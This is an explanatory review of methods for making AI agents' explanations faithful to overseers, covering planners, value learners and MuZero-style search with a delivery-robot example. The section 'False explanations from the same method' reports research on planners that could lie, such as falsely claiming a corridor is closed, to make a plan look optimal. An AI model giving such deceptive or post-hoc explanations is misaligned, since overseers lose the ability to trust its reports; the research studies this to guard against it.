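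The audit can still miss a better plan, though, because a heuristic that led the planner away from it the first time may do so again when the user asks about it. A different planner might find that plan, but its success would not show why the first one failed. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) also argues that users in safety-critical work would not accept explanations from a planner or model other than the one they use and trust.

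Anyone who wants to know how the planner reached its choice needs a record of its search. Krarup and colleagues cite an interactive display of a planner's search tree as an example of this kind of explanation. Such a record can be faithful to the process, but a large tree full of heuristic estimates is more useful to an engineer repairing the planner than to an overseer who must approve a delivery.

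### Correcting what the listener believes

Some plans look wrong only because the listener lacks information. Suppose a colleague doesn't know that the trolleys are blocking the corridor. The colleague thinks the corridor route would take 11 minutes, so the robot's 12-minute trip by lift looks wasteful. The robot could avoid the question by doing what the colleague expects, which researchers call *explicable* planning, but it would have to clear the trolleys first, and the delivery would take 15 minutes. Or it could take the lift and say "there are trolleys in the corridor".

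Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) call this second approach *model reconciliation*. They write the robot's model as Mᴿ, the human's version of it as Mᴴ, and the robot's optimal plan as π*. An explanation is a set of changes that turns Mᴴ into an updated model M′. It is *complete* if

cost of π* in M′ = lowest cost of any plan in M′

An explanation is complete if, after hearing it, the human also finds the robot's plan optimal. The preferred explanation is the smallest complete one. To find it, the software starts from the human's model and tries single changes, then combinations of them, until the robot's plan becomes optimal. Every change must agree with the robot's own model.

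The explanation therefore depends on what the listener already knows. The colleague who hasn't heard about the trolleys only needs to be told about them. A colleague who knows about them but thinks they take half a minute to clear would estimate 11.5 minutes for the corridor plan, and needs to be told that clearing them takes 4 minutes. Both explanations can be faithful, because each reports part of the model that produced the plan.

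A short explanation can leave other mistakes in the user's understanding uncorrected. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. Its "tuck" action does both. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks before moving. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because the user still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso. A longer explanation, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it, remains valid whatever else the user learns.

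In tests, the researchers created human models by deleting parts of the robot's model. In four rover problems with ten differences between the two models, one or two corrections were enough to explain the plan. In four logistics problems with five differences, explaining the plan took four or five corrections. The search gets much slower as the number of differences grows, and one block-stacking problem with ten differences took almost two hours.

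Chakraborti and colleagues (2018) also checked whether people explain plans this way. Participants played a robot in a damaged building and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 free to explain as they liked mostly marked every difference. The 10 told to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that made the plan optimal. Both groups were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many in the first group also added written comments.

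The method makes two large assumptions, that the robot knows what the person believes and that the person can work out optimal plans as well as the planner can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that the first assumption is unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe. It instead uses a language model to predict, from the user's question and the robot's own data, where the user's model differs from the robot's. This removes the need for a complete human model, but the explanation now also depends on a guess about what the user has misunderstood.

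### False explanations from the same method

The search for an explanation stops when the plan looks optimal to the listener. The explanation stays true only because a separate rule requires every change to the listener's model to match the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive people. For example, the delivery robot could tell the colleague that the corridor is closed for repairs. The lift plan would then be optimal in the colleague's model. The robot would take the lift as promised and deliver the parcel in 12 minutes, so nothing the colleague saw would reveal the lie. But the colleague would wait for the repairs to finish instead of moving the trolleys, which would open the corridor.

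Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe a case in which lying is also more efficient. After an earthquake, a rescuer takes a roundabout route through a building because rubble blocks several passages. A teammate with the old map expects the rescuer to use a door on the left. A truthful explanation of the route has to list every pile of rubble, whereas "the door on the left is blocked" is false but explains the route in one sentence. An algorithm that searches for the shortest convincing explanation would choose the lie unless it were ruled out.

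The researchers asked people how acceptable this would be. They assigned 49 participants to judge a human lying to another human, 50 to judge a robot lying to a human, and 48 to judge a human lying to a robot. Opinions tended to split in two. Support was highest, at about 60%, when a human lied to a robot. Support fell when participants learned that the teammate would find out, except when that teammate was a robot. The study was a thought experiment about attitudes, so it doesn't show how often such explanations would fool anyone.

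Responses to another survey question bear more directly on faithfulness, because many people accepted a true reason that played no part in the decision. The rescuer could say that the left and right parts of the building are not connected on the upper side of the map, though the rescuer did not use this fact when planning the route. When one human said this to another, more than half of participants approved and only 15% objected. Approval was about ten points higher when a robot said it to a human.

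If the planner's model is written down, a separate program can check each claim in an explanation against it. The program can reject "the corridor is closed for repairs" because the model contains no such fact. This check works only if the overseer has access to the model the planner actually used and the explanation makes only claims the program can look up.

Newer systems make the second condition harder to meet because language models write the final explanation. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues built such a system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) for problems in which an agent cannot achieve all its goals. For example, a parent might have time to cook dinner or take the children to a match, but not both. Its conventional algorithms find the smallest sets of goals that conflict. Its language models translate the user's question into a formal query and the formal answer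 into ordinary prose.

In their study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon with either this chat system or fixed question and answer templates. The chat group rated the explanations as more helpful, but the groups' average task scores did not differ significantly (20.8 and 20.5 out of 27). The researchers checked 100 of the chat group's questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether the prose explanations matched the formal answers, so the prose could be wrong even when the planner and the conflict analysis were right.

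### When the model is wrong about the world

Plan adherence is easy to check here, because the plan lists every action in advance. Forecast accuracy depends on the model. If someone moved the trolleys an hour ago and nobody updated the robot's facts, the robot will still take the lift and give the trolleys as its reason. Replanning with the corridor won't reveal the mistake, because the second plan comes from the same outdated facts.

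Software can catch some of these errors while the agent is working. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that inspects a series of points. Before it sets off, its software lists the facts about the surroundings that the plan relies on, such as which waypoints are connected. At time 215, while inspecting one point, the vehicle observed that two waypoints further along were not connected. The plan required it to travel between them at time 401, so the software could replan well in advance and explain why by naming the changed fact and the later action that would have failed.

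Such a list would not catch every error that affects a choice. If the three lift actions now together take 14 minutes instead of 9, all the preconditions still hold and the robot completes its plan as shown. But the trip takes 17 minutes, 2 more than clearing the trolleys and using the corridor. The robot will keep choosing the lift until someone times the journey and corrects the model.

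## Agents that learn values but never write out a plan

A symbolic planner can answer "why not the corridor?" by replanning, because someone has given it a model of the building. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no such model. They learn from experience a number for how good each action tends to be, then take the action with the highest number. They don't simulate the future before acting, so they produce no rollout when they choose. An engineer who wants to show overseers a predicted future must reconstruct one afterwards or change how the agent learns.

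### How Q-learning works

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every action a in every state s. The entry estimates the expected return of taking that action and then choosing the best actions from there on. After each step, the software adjusts one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table. The best-known version is the deep Q-network (DQN).

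Suppose the delivery robot learns this way, with a reward of −1 for every minute and γ = 1. It drives to the lift in 3 minutes, rides for 4 and drives to the lab in 2. Once the entry for riding the lift has settled at −6, each drive to the lift moves the entry for that route towards −3 − 6 = −9. The robot never has to predict the ride, because the −6 already includes the rewards for the ride and the drive to the lab.

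The entry for the corridor is about −10, the average of many 8-minute trips and a few 28-minute ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, a blocked trip moves it from −10 to −11.8, and a clear trip after that moves it back to −11.42. Neither update records anything about trolleys. A corridor that always took ten minutes would end up with the same entry.

The explanation "the lift scored −9 and the corridor −10" is therefore faithful, because those scores determined the robot's choice. But it is almost useless to an overseer, because nobody could work out from the scores that moving the trolleys would help.

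Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. A drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52 respectively, which makes the two routes look similar, although the first gives all its reward at the end and the second gives a little at every step.

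### Two routes with the same value

Yau and colleagues proved that this loss of information is unavoidable. Their proof uses a small decision process with two routes, both of which have a value of 2. The value doesn't show which route the agent will take, so no method can recover the intended future from the value alone. They conclude that the agent has to collect the necessary information while it learns.

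The theorem is narrower than it may sound. A reviewer of Yau and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference read the proof as a single counterexample, which establishes that reconstruction sometimes fails rather than that it always does. (The reviewer thought that even this cast doubt on explanations reconstructed afterwards.)

An engineer also usually has more than one value to work with. Given the whole table and a simulator, they can repeatedly look up the best action in the current state and simulate it until the route ends. This recovers the agent's route except where two actions tie, as in the theorem's example. Ties are common on grids, where going north and then east takes as long as east and then north. If the agent's code always picks the first of the tied actions, a simulation running the same code will still recover the route. If the code picks at random, the agent had no single intended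 route to recover.

So the theorem doesn't prevent engineers from finding out what a value learner will do. It is harder to recover the experience behind its values. Two robots could have identical value tables even though one learned in a building with trolleys and the other in a building with a slow but reliable corridor. If engineers simulated both robots in the same building, the rollouts would be identical and would misrepresent at least one robot's reasons.

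### Recording the expected future during training

Yau and colleagues' solution is to learn a second table alongside Q, which they call a *belief map* and write as H. For each state and action, H(s,a) holds a whole map, with one number for every state x and action b that might come later. The number is the expected discounted count of how often the agent will be in x and take b:

H(s,a)[x,b] = expected value of Σ γᵗ × (1 if the agent is in x and takes b at step t, otherwise 0)

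The agent learns H from the same steps as Q, with an update of the same form:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a\*) − H(s,a)]

Here 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. For the delivery robot, the two maps at the mailroom would settle at these values:

| Possible later step | Reward | Expected count, lift | Expected count, corridor |
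|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to lift | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ride lift | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive to lab | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive along clear corridor | −8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Get through blocked corridor | −28 | 0 | 0.1 |

If we multiply each count by its reward and add up the results, we get −9 for the lift and −10 for the corridor, which are the Q-values. Yau and colleagues prove that this always works for tables:

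Σ H(s,a)[x,b] × R(x,b) = Q(s,a)

where R(x,b) is the reward for taking b in x. The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the two sides are equal at first. Now suppose they are equal before some update. Multiplying the update for H by the rewards turns 1(s,a) into r, H(s′,a\*) into Q(s′,a\*) and H(s,a) into Q(s,a). Because a\* is the best action in s′, the result is exactly the update for Q, and the two sides are still equal afterwards. The argument requires both tables to use the same experiences, learning rate and discount, and each state and action to have a fixed reward.

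The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks. Many states share weights, so an update for one state also changes the predictions for others. The networks for Q and H make different errors, which need not cancel. An engineer can still multiply the predicted map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q-value, but a good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the theorem's example a map of the wrong route would also multiply out to 2. The link between the map and the agent is that both learned from the same experience.

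The size of the belief maps is also a problem. A task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values, but its belief maps contain 9 million numbers. Towers and colleagues say nobody has shown such state-based methods to scale to complex environments.

The idea is close to the *successor representation*, which dates from 1993. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it informally as how often the agent is likely to pass through a given state. Its original attraction was its flexibility, since it gives the values of a fixed policy under any new rewards without planning or rollouts, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. An overseer could use a belief map in the same way. If a blockage added 5 minutes instead of 20, the corridor would be worth 0.9 × −8 + 0.1 × −13 = −8.5, and the robot should prefer it to the lift.

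A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it cannot show when anything happens. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) train separate predictors to estimate the chance of each event at each future step. They tested this on a simulated taxi that must deliver a passenger before it runs out of fuel, with a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high chance of a pickup at steps 4–5 and a drop-off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would refuel first and pick up the passenger at step 18 or later. Comparing these predictions shows an overseer the fuel level at which the taxi changes its strategy, which neither a Q-value nor a single rollout would reveal.

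Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with exact calculations and found average squared errors below 0.001, but the largest errors were about 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected. A contrastive explanation needs forecasts for both the chosen and the rejected action, and the forecast for the rejected action may occasionally be badly wrong. The exact calculations also describe the taxi's real surroundings, so even a predictor that matched them perfectly would not reveal any mistaken expectation the taxi had learned in training.

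### When the map and the simulation disagree

In Yau and colleagues' study, a blackjack agent stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map shows that it overestimated the risk of going bust. A forward simulation deals cards at their true odds, so it shows the agent stopping early but not why.

The same thing could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose trolleys block the corridor on 2% of trips, but the robot learned from a log of ten corridor trips, one of which was blocked. It will value the corridor at −10 and take the lift. A simulation with the true odds gives an average of 8.4 minutes for the corridor, which makes taking the lift look like a mistake. The belief map explains the choice by showing 0.1 expected blockages.

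The map is the more faithful account of why the robot acted as it did, because it preserves the mistaken expectation that produced the value. The simulation is a better guide to what will happen now. An overseer would benefit from seeing both, since the gap between 10% and 2% shows that the robot needs more training data and that moving the trolleys would help very little.

Still, the robot uses Q to choose its actions, so an experimenter could erase the map H without changing any of its moves, and the map would fail a strict test of causal dependence. The map and the robot's behaviour are connected through training. If the experimenter deleted the blocked trip from the log and retrained the robot, the expected blockages would fall from 0.1 to 0, the corridor's value would rise from −10 to −8, and the robot would switch routes. A second NeurIPS reviewer of Yau and colleagues asked for evidence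 of this kind, such as using a map to change an agent's behaviour or testing the method on an agent whose intentions were known in advance.

It is also unclear how often the map and the forward simulation differ in practice. One reviewer wondered what the maps add to a simulation, which is easy to run. After seeing an example where the two differed, the reviewer agreed that the issue was probably real but noted that the example had been engineered. The conference's summary of the reviews of Yau and colleagues also included a request for experiments showing that such mismatches arise in the real world. Mismatches are most likely where training data are scarce or out of date. An agent with plentiful experience of its environment should have a map that agrees with the simulation, in which case the simulation is the easier option.

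### Simulating the user's alternative

Van der Waa and colleagues' method, which simulates a policy with a transition model, also has a way of handling foils. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. A planner would add the user's suggestion to the problem as a constraint. Van der Waa and colleagues adjust the values instead:

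Q_foil(s,a) = Q_agent(s,a) + Q_user(s,a)

The software learns Q_user by simulation. It gives the user's preferred actions just enough extra value to outrank the agent's own, and this bonus fades with distance from the current state. The foil agent therefore starts by acting as the user suggested and gradually returns to the original agent's learned behaviour. The software simulates the foil's policy and the original agent's policy, uses classifiers to translate the states into concepts such as "next to the monster", and reports the consequences that occur under only one of them.

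This is a sensible answer to "what if you had done it my way?", because the foil agent behaves like the original after the suggestion ends. But Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, call these explanations unsound, because the agent does not use the simulation to form its preferences. Ruggeri and colleagues add that the method shows only the most likely course of events, which would leave out the blockage in the delivery robot example.

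In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped them more. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave a lot of information. The researchers caution that explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial because the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the agent's behavior better.

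### Learning where the rewards come from

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a different kind of record. They train an *influence predictor* for each source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous staircase, while the agent learns. Each predictor receives the agent's experiences but only its own source's rewards, with any minus sign removed. It learns towards the target

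U(s,a) = |r| + γ max U(s′,a′)

When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the software simulates the agent's route and the user's route, averages each influence along both, and describes the difference in words. The explanation might be that the upper route passes through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles.

Because the formula takes a maximum, the predictor for a source of danger estimates how soon an agent could reach the danger if it headed straight for it. The real agent steers away, so the prediction measures closeness to danger, not the chance of harm, though it can be misread as a report of what the agent expected. In the grid experiment, the predictors also discounted future rewards much more heavily than the agent did. They used a discount of 0.5 and the agent used 0.99, so a reward ten steps away kept about 0.1% of its weight for the predictors and 90% for the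 agent.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested faithfulness by checking whether the predictors could reproduce the agent's choices. Choosing the action with the highest positive influence minus negative influence matched the agent 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the influences matched it 76% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, and to more than 90% at higher thresholds. In the survival game Crafter, they compared the summed influences with the agent's own values over nine runs and found an average error of 3.13%.

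These figures are encouraging, but a small error in the values can still hide the reason for a choice. In the grid study, one pair of routes had average values of 9.85 and 9.69, a difference of less than 2%. The test also cannot establish that the influence named in an explanation was the one that mattered, because the predictors have no effect on the agent and a good surrogate would agree with the agent too.

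The explanations did help people. In an online study, 81 participants guessed whether an agent would go up or down in three grids. The researchers chose the dangerous object after the first guess so that the guess was always wrong, and participants then had to learn from the explanation. The share who got both remaining grids right was:

- 86% with experiential explanations
- 67% with the average Q-values of the two routes
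- 63% with a heatmap of the agent's values
- 55% with no explanation

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. The experiential explanations were also the only ones that named the dangerous object, which participants needed to know. A post-hoc rationale that named it would probably have worked as well. The study is good evidence for telling people which feature of the world matters, but weaker evidence for this method of finding it.

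### Making the message affect the action

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *correlationally* faithful if the agent's behaviour is consistent with it, and *causally* faithful if changing the explanation changes the behaviour to match. The influence predictors pass a test of correlational faithfulness but cannot pass a test of causal faithfulness.

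Roy and colleagues tried to build an agent that passes both. Their agent searches a five-room building for ducks with made-up tags such as "dax" and "kleeg". An instruction names the duck to collect, and the agent has to remember which room each duck is in. The tags are shuffled between trials 10% of the time.

The usual way to make such a memory readable is a decoder, in this case a small network that translates the memory into a message such as "the dax is in the red room." The message shows what information the memory contains, but the agent may not use that information, and editing the message has no effect on the agent. Roy and colleagues then fed the message back into the agent as an input, but this barely helped because the memory already contained the same information, so the agent didn't need the message.

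Causal Self-Talk removes this redundancy during training. The software sometimes replaces the agent's memory with the memory from the start of the episode but leaves the latest message in place. The agent can then find out where the ducks are only from the message, so it learns to use it. Roy and colleagues tried three training goals:

- earn as much reward as possible after the memory is replaced
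- reconstruct the lost memory from the message
- act as the agent would have acted with its memory intact

The researchers tested this by inserting a message that named a random room as the wanted duck's location and watching where the agent went. With the ordinary decoder, the message had no influence on the agent, and feeding it back produced results only slightly above chance. When the message had a fixed format, all three versions of Causal Self-Talk made the agent much more likely to go to the named room. When the message was a sentence, training for reward worked best, training to imitate the original behaviour worked moderately well, and memory reconstruction gave little benefit.

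All these agents, including those with plain decoders, had similar correlational faithfulness. An overseer who only compared messages with behaviour could not have told which agents used their messages. This is a good reason to judge influence predictors on more than their agreement figures.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that, in their experiments, changing the message had its full effect only if they also reset the agent's memory to its starting state. This shows that the agent can act on the message, but in normal operation the memory is intact and may still determine most of the agent's behavior. They expect that training with memories from later in the episode would help. The messages also describe where things are now, not what the agent plans to do, although Roy and colleagues think the method could extend to goals and plans.

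### Computing the value from predictions

Lin and colleagues get causal dependence more simply, by making the agent compute its values from readable predictions. A designer picks features that people understand, such as fuel use or damage to a base. One network predicts the expected discounted total of each feature after each action, and a second network combines an action's predicted totals into its Q-value.

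The delivery robot could predict its travel minutes and its number of blockages, and compute the value as −(minutes) − 20 × (blockages). The predictions are 9 and 0 for the lift, and 8 and 0.1 for the corridor, so the values are again −9 and −10. The lift takes one more minute of travel but avoids two minutes of expected waiting. This comparison answers the overseer's contrastive question with the numbers the robot used to choose. If an experimenter lowered the corridor's predicted blockages below 0.05, the robot would take the corridor.

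When the combination isn't a simple weighted sum, Lin and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients to divide the difference between two values among the features. They then show the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. They also train the two networks separately, so training on reward cannot make the first network encode something else in its "fuel" prediction.

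Agents with this structure did as well as standard DQNs at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, and as well or better in Tug of War, a strategy game where each player defends two lanes. The explanations also exposed mistakes. In one Tug of War match, the agent faced a heavy attack in the bottom lane and had 1,500 minerals to spend, but added only one building there and lost. According to the explanation, the agent predicted that a larger purchase would defend the lane, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the top lane later. Lin and colleagues traced this to the agent's training, in which its opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

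Towers and colleagues apply the same principle to time. Their network predicts the reward at each of the next 40 steps, plus one figure for everything later, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum. In Space Invaders, the forecast peaked every 8 or 9 steps, matching how often the agent can shoot an alien. Existing agents need retraining to work this way, and the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games tested. But the forecasts explain the retrained agent, which may play well for different reasons than the original. The forecasts also show only when rewards are predicted to come, not what will earn them.

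Lin and colleagues' features show what the agent predicts, provided that the designer has thought of the right ones, but they don't show how the agent makes those predictions. If the delivery robot's network predicted blockages from the day of the week and never used its camera, the comparison of 9 minutes with 10 would still be a faithful account of the choice. The overseer would learn that the robot made the choice because it predicted blockages, but not that it would keep predicting them after someone had moved the trolleys.

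## Agents that search with a learned model before acting

Unlike a value learner, DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero simulate many possible continuations before each move and compare the results. Because these simulations happen before the choice and influence it, they seem like good material for a faithful explanation. But there are often hundreds of them, most stop long before the end of the game, and MuZero's simulated states need not resemble real ones.

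### Simulating to choose and simulating to learn

AlphaZero simulates with the actual rules of chess, shogi or Go, while MuZero uses a model it learns from experience. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games without being given their rules and set a record on 57 Atari video games.

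Dreamer, another family of agents, also learns a world model but generates imagined trajectories with it only during training, adjusting the policy to earn more reward in them. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) point out in *What model does MuZero learn?* that Dreamer uses this imagined data only to compute its policy. When the trained agent acts, the world model compresses the latest observation and the policy uses the result to choose an action, without simulating what comes next.

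An engineer can still generate a rollout from a Dreamer agent's model. Wenninghoff (2024), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, built a prototype that does this when a user asks about the agent's last action. The prototype runs the usual loop of world model and policy until it predicts that the agent has reached its goal, then shows the user the rollout as a series of images.

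Because the loop uses the agent's own policy and world model, it can expose mistaken predictions the agent learned in training. But the software produces the trajectory to explain an action the policy has already selected. If the delivery robot worked this way, an experimenter could delete the imagined lift ride and the robot would still take the lift. Wenninghoff also found that the imagined world doesn't persist. If the agent walks in a circle in that world, the place it started from may have changed when it returns, which is a serious flaw in a forecast of a route through a building.

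### How Monte Carlo tree search chooses an action

AlphaZero and MuZero use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current situation, and each action leads to a new predicted state. In MuZero, one simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the software keeps taking the action with the highest score until it reaches an action it hasn't tried.
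2. Expansion: the model predicts the reward and the next state for that action, and the software adds the state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: a neural network estimates the value of the new state, meaning the return still to come. (Traditional versions play random moves from there instead.)
4. Backup: the software adds the result to the average of every action along the path and increases each one's visit count by one.

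The score used for selection is

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of action a so far. The *prior*, P(s,a), is the probability that the policy network assigns to the action before any search. N(s,a) is the action's visit count, N(s) is the total for all actions in that state, and c is a number that starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is larger for actions with a high prior or few visits.

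Suppose the delivery robot has run 300 simulations, 200 of the lift and 100 of the corridor. Every lift trip took 9 minutes. Of the corridor trips, 90 took 8 minutes and 10 took 28, for an average of 10. The software rescales times so that 8 minutes counts as 1 and 28 minutes as 0, which gives the lift an average of 0.95 and the corridor 0.90. If the network gave both routes a prior of 0.5, the scores are:

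- lift: 0.95 + 0.055 = 1.005
- corridor: 0.90 + 0.108 = 1.008

The next simulation therefore goes to the corridor because it has had fewer visits, even though its average is worse. Over many simulations, the better action still gets more visits.

When the search ends, MuZero picks each action with a probability proportional to N(s,a)^(1/T), where N(s,a) is the action's visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. With T close to 0, the robot almost always takes the lift. With T = 1, it takes the corridor one time in three, and part of the explanation for that choice is that the software picked at random.

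MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. Most of these simulations stop well before the end of the game, and the value network estimates the outcome from there. A simulated path for the delivery robot might end at the lift door with an estimate of 6 more minutes. If the robot chooses the lift because of that estimate, the reason for its choice is in the value network rather than in the steps the search simulated.

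### One branch out of a hundred

An interface designer can't show an overseer 300 simulations. Showing only the most typical one for each route would put an 8-minute corridor trip beside a 9-minute lift trip, making the robot's correct choice of the lift look wrong. An overseer who relied on this comparison and sent the robot along the corridor would add a minute per trip on average. Showing a blocked corridor trip instead would make the robot's choice look right, but it would exaggerate the lift's advantage by suggesting that the corridor takes 28 minutes.

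Both branches are part of the computation, but neither alone determined the choice. Deleting one of the 8-minute trips only raises the corridor's average from 10 to 10.02 minutes. Deleting one of the blocked trips lowers it to 9.82, and the lift is still better. An experimenter would have to delete six of the ten blocked trips to bring the corridor's average below 9. The choice depends on how many simulations ended each way, so a single branch fails the test of causal dependence even though the whole set passes it. A short sentence such as "90 of 100 simulated corridor trips took 8 minutes and 10 took 28" would explain the choice better than a video.

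The software should also save the original search. If it instead ran 100 new corridor simulations with the same 10% risk, there would be about a 2% chance that four or fewer would be blocked. The corridor would then average less than 9 minutes, and the new search would appear to support a choice that the robot didn't make.

The original MuZero could not produce these 100 different trips because its model is deterministic and predicts a single next state for each action. It could learn that the corridor is worth −10 without representing a clear trip or a blocked one. *Stochastic MuZero*, a later version described in *Reinforcement Learning*, allows for chance events, such as the dice in backgammon.

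In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a deterministic model on a game in which a quarter of the agent's moves randomly failed. The agent's character gradually faded away in the predicted images because the model could not predict the character's position with certainty.

### Explaining the whole tree

Several researchers have tried to explain the search's statistics instead of displaying a branch. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built for a library of more than 1,400 games. The system uses fixed rules to pick out the important numbers and inserts them into sentence templates.

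Their examples show that the obvious explanation, "this move had the best chance of winning", can be misleading. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the agent chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, although the search gave 95 other moves higher estimates, including one of 100%. Estimates that extreme probably come from moves that the search tried only a few times. The agent also used a second statistic, which measures how well a move does whenever someone plays it later in a simulation, and the chosen move scored slightly better on that. The system reported that the agent did not choose the move for its win probability and named the second statistic as an influence.

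This is more faithful than a tidy explanation about winning chances, but it is hard to read. Kowalski and colleagues describe the sentences as repetitive and too technical, and suggest having a language model rewrite them.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to answer users' questions about a search. The software saves the search tree at each decision. When a user asks a question, the language model identifies the state, action or path it refers to, and a rule-based check determines whether the tree has enough evidence for an answer. If it doesn't, the software runs more simulations from the relevant point. The language model then writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risks.

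They tested this with 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes. The language model identified the right action in 15 cases and the right state in 20, and 15 of its answers included all the key evidence the researchers were looking for. But they checked only whether the answer mentioned the evidence, which isn't enough. Their own sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next, and it never mentions moving up. The tree was faithful, but the language model introduced errors when describing it.

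The extra simulations also create a different problem, because they produce evidence the agent did not have when it chose. If the agent's search tried an action 5 times and the explainer tries it another 500 times, the new estimate is a better guide to whether the agent chose well, but the agent based its choice on the first 5 tries. As with replanning in a symbolic planner, the answer should keep the evidence the agent had separate from the evidence gathered for the user.

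### States that need not match the world

MuZero's simulated states are lists of numbers produced by three connected functions:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts a reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state, and estimates its value and the probability of each action.

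During training, the software takes a stretch of real experience, runs the model through the same actions for five steps, and compares the outputs with what happened. The training loss at each step is

loss = (reward error) + (value error) + (policy error)

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. The target for the policy is the set of visit counts from the search, and the target for the value comes from later rewards. No term compares the hidden state with the real state, so training only rewards a hidden state for being useful in predicting those three quantities. As Schrittwieser and colleagues put it, the agent is free to make up its own internal rules for the game, whichever ones help it plan best.

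Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if planning with it gives the same values as planning in the real environment. For the delivery robot, trolleys and a wet floor might both delay a corridor trip by 20 minutes, so a value-equivalent model could use the same hidden state for both. A decoder might draw trolleys every time. The predicted delay would be right, but the picture would show a cause that the model doesn't represent, and when the floor was wet, an overseer would send someone to move trolleys that weren't there.

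Some later versions tie the hidden states more closely to observations. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that EfficientZero adds a penalty when the predicted hidden state differs from the one the network computes from the next real observation. This makes the two states more consistent, but it doesn't require either to contain everything an overseer would want to see.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

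He et al. tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 80 agents on three tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout) and compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real ones. The predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily over 5 to 10 steps, even for the agent's usual behaviour.

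They also ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely the agent was to take it. The less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its rewards. This is a problem for an overseer's contrastive questions, such as "why not the corridor?", because the foil is an action the agent tends to avoid. The prediction may still be a faithful account of why the agent avoided the foil, since the agent used that prediction, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened.

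The policy network's prior partly protects the agent from these errors by steering the search towards familiar actions. When He and colleagues gave every action an equal prior and replaced the value network with simulated play, search with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks but worked to some extent in the pole task.

The prior can also determine the choice before any simulation runs. Suppose the delivery robot's network gives the corridor a prior of 1%, and the software gives untried actions a value of 0. After 300 simulations of the lift, the corridor's score is 0.22 and the lift's is 1.02, so the search has never tried the corridor and the tree contains no rollout of it. The correct answer to the overseer's question is that the policy network ruled the corridor out, and that network is as hard to interpret as any other.

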